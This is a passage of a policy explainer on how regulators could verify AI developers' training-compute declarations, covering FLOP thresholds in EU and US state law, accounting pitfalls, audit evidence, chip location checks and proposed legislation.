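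Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has received are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The weights alone would not reveal the number of training tokens. The regulation doesn't name the cluster that trained the model, so it is unclear whether the Commission could demand access to it. Staff are also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit in July.

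American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's legislature used the same number in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. Most duties under both laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

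| | Who reports | Who can check | Does an outsider have to verify the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | the developer, to the Commission | the AI Office and experts it appoints | no, but the AI Office can investigate |
| California | the developer, to the public and the state | the attorney general, through the courts | no |
| New York | the developer, to the public and the state | the attorney general, through the courts | no |
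| Illinois | the developer | an independent auditor, every year from 2028 | depends on what the audit covers |

The Illinois audits could give outsiders a regular chance to examine a compute figure, but outsiders have no agreed technical test to apply.

### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold. If the estimate is off by up to 30%, the true total could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The 30% margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is over it.

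Now suppose that one trillion of those tokens are synthetic. An earlier model of the same size wrote ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the Commission's guidelines count the computation for all ten trillion, including the discarded text. Each token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations:

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The correct total is therefore 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. A few plausible mistakes would change the answer:

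| How the developer counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and all the synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes |
| Training and only the synthetic text it kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | no |
| Training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Training only, plus a repeated forward pass to save memory | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes |

The last row gives the right answer only because its two mistakes offset each other. It leaves out the synthetic text but includes repeated operations, which the guidelines exclude. Even without synthetic data, the hardware method could put the model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The training would take about 6.3 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but a developer that assumed 45% would report 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

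Numerical variation doesn't change the compute total. A rerun may produce slightly different weights, but the numbers of parameters and tokens stay the same. Even an exact rerun wouldn't reveal that the developer had left out the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate synthetic text. Every segment of training could match bit for bit, because the earlier model wrote the text before the training run began.

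An exact rerun can help catch a different accounting error, because it would reveal the number format used in training. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the format, but an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed in its calculation would report half the true figure.

The guidelines recommend the 6ND formula only for "large" models, for which the extra computation for attention is negligible, but their test for "large" appears to be wrong. It compares the model's number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, while Kaplan and colleagues' equations use the model's width instead of its parameter count. For 128,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,700, and every modern language model passes the test because it has far more parameters than that. Yet at that length, a model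 16,000 numbers wide does about two thirds more arithmetic than the formula gives. If the example model had that width and read a sixth of its training tokens at that length, the extra attention would add about 10^24 FLOP, enough to bring a 9.0 × 10^24 estimate up to the threshold.

The guidelines don't count the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose knowledge a developer transfers to a smaller "student" model. Ansari cites research showing that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never deploy it, and sell a student that falls below it. Even a perfectly accurate FLOP count would not close this gap.

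A company that modifies someone else's model faces another threshold, normally a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. A modification that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the first threshold but above the second, so the company's legal status would depend on how much the original developer disclosed.

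### Which evidence suits which purpose?

Cloud bills are the easiest evidence to get. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record the type of chips, the chip-hours, the network layout and the power draw, partly for billing. Auditors can use these records to check whether a declared total is plausible. The records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can divide its work among several companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could appear as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. An auditor would have to combine the companies' records to see the whole run.

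Physical inspection is also available now and needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a data centre continuously. The other methods offer more detail about the computing work, with the limits described in earlier sections.

| Evidence | Routine audit | Enforcement case | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and chip-hours | test whether the declared total is plausible | can contradict a declaration, especially if they come from a separate company | weak, because a state may control the cloud company |
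| Signed logs | show which records the operator committed to, and when | can prove that someone changed a record later | useful if both sides can check the device that makes them |
| Attestations | identify the chip and its starting software | support a claim about a particular machine | weak alone if the operator controls the building |
| Sampled reruns | confirm declared segments of training | strong if a large mismatch repeats and the operator's experts can reproduce it | promising, but nobody has shown it for a frontier training run |
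| Inspections | compare the chips on site with the register | can document undeclared chips | strong at known sites, with intelligence needed to find others |

Evidence that is adequate for a routine audit may not be enough for enforcement. Suppose a cloud company's bills show 6.3 million H100-hours. In a routine audit, that is consistent with the developer's declaration of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the auditor could reasonably accept it. In an enforcement case about the 10^25 threshold, the bills would not be enough, because the same chip-hours at 45% utilisation would exceed the threshold. The regulator would also need the developer's training logs or a timed rerun.

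### From a mismatch to a penalty

A statistical mismatch is a good reason to question a developer, but it often isn't strong enough evidence to justify a penalty. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 declarations, 10 of which are false, and the test flags 95% of the false declarations and 5% of the honest ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 false declarations and 49.5 honest ones, so only about 16% of the flagged declarations will be false.

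If auditors add a second test that has the same error rates but errs for unrelated reasons, 78% of the developers that fail both have made false declarations. Among developers that fail a third such test as well, the figure is about 99%. Cloud bills could provide one of these tests, but repeating the rerun could not, because some honest developers would get a mismatch again.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a difference between two sets of weights, whatever its size, doesn't establish intent or negligence. An honest estimate that turns out to be 20% too low doesn't automatically break the law.

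Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions, under strict conditions. An auditor who relies on a rerun should therefore expect them to scrutinise its code, tolerance and choice of samples. They could easily challenge a rerun that only the auditor can repeat.

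The regulator can use the mismatch as a reason to demand the training logs, the cloud contracts and the calculation behind the declared total, so it may not have to prove cheating from the mismatch itself. According to Mondaq, ignoring such a request or answering it falsely can lead to a fine of the same maximum size. A developer that made an honest mistake can correct it at this stage, while one that lied has to produce more records that agree with one another.

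### Where is the chip?

Location verification is the hardware check closest to becoming a legal requirement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export restrictions, enough for 27 clusters of 16,384 chips each. These chips could be missing from the register an auditor uses to account for compute.

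Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote a 2026 report on the subject with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four of their criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

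In a ping-based check, a trusted server times how long a chip takes to sign and return a fresh random number. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 4 milliseconds, the device that signed it must be within 600 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby one. A smuggler can also fool the check by copying the chip's key into a device in Singapore.

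The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still says ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Setting up a network of several dozen servers and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, according to research Ansari cites. Investigating the alerts would cost extra, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the responsible US agency as severely short of resources.

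Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. On 3 December 2026, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package. Eastland writes that the bill would now accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The CSET researchers judged inventory tools insufficiently secure, so how secure the tracking is will depend largely on which tools the Commerce Department accepts.

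Days before the bill passed this stage, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible on a large scale.

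US export rules already depend on who uses a chip. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company with computing power from chips it already has, so it could break the rule without moving any chips. An auditor would need customer records to detect this, and also logs or reruns to learn what the customer computed.

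### What governments could fund or require

Several 2026 proposals would have governments invest in verification before they rely on it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make faster development of verification technology one of seven areas for US action, so that parties that don't trust each other can make agreements. They argue that any policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers they worry about never arise. Research funding meets that test fairly well, because companies could also use better attestation to reassure their customers.

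Ansari names four priorities for research funding: counting operations on the chip, proofs of training, FlexHEG's separate guarantee processor, and licences that the hardware enforces. Meanwhile, governments could agree on standards for registers of chips, hardware security and checks on cloud customers' identities. A register would be useful even if the more ambitious hardware failed, because compute accounting starts with a count of the chips.

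Ansari opposes mandating mechanisms that don't yet work, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Other objections would remain even if the technology did work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would weaken foreign trust in American technology. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export controls lead the rival country to develop its own chips faster. A mandate could also shut out owners of older chips.

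The argument for a mandate is that chipmakers may not move quickly without one. Nvidia's announcement came when legislation was close, although that doesn't prove the bill caused it. Governments can also demand changes to chips more easily while only a few companies can make the best ones, and Ansari estimates that this period could end between about 2032 and 2036. Even if work on counting operations began now, chips with that feature might not be in wide use until 2032 to 2034, so the period could end first if governments wait for years of research before requiring it.

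Voluntary promises avoid the problem of premature rules but give an auditor little to enforce. President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" that says each company should have four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in it is legally binding. The article's author used to negotiate security agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

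The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A November draft would generally let states enforce laws that protect the public at least as well, which might preserve the Illinois audits.

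Legislators could prepare for better checks without requiring new chips. They could make developers keep their chip-hour records, software versions and batch order, and commit to hashes of their checkpoints during training. Full checkpoints take up far more space than hashes, so legislators would have to specify how many to keep and for how long. The requirement would also have to be in place before training starts, because an auditor can't recover a checkpoint that the developer never saved.
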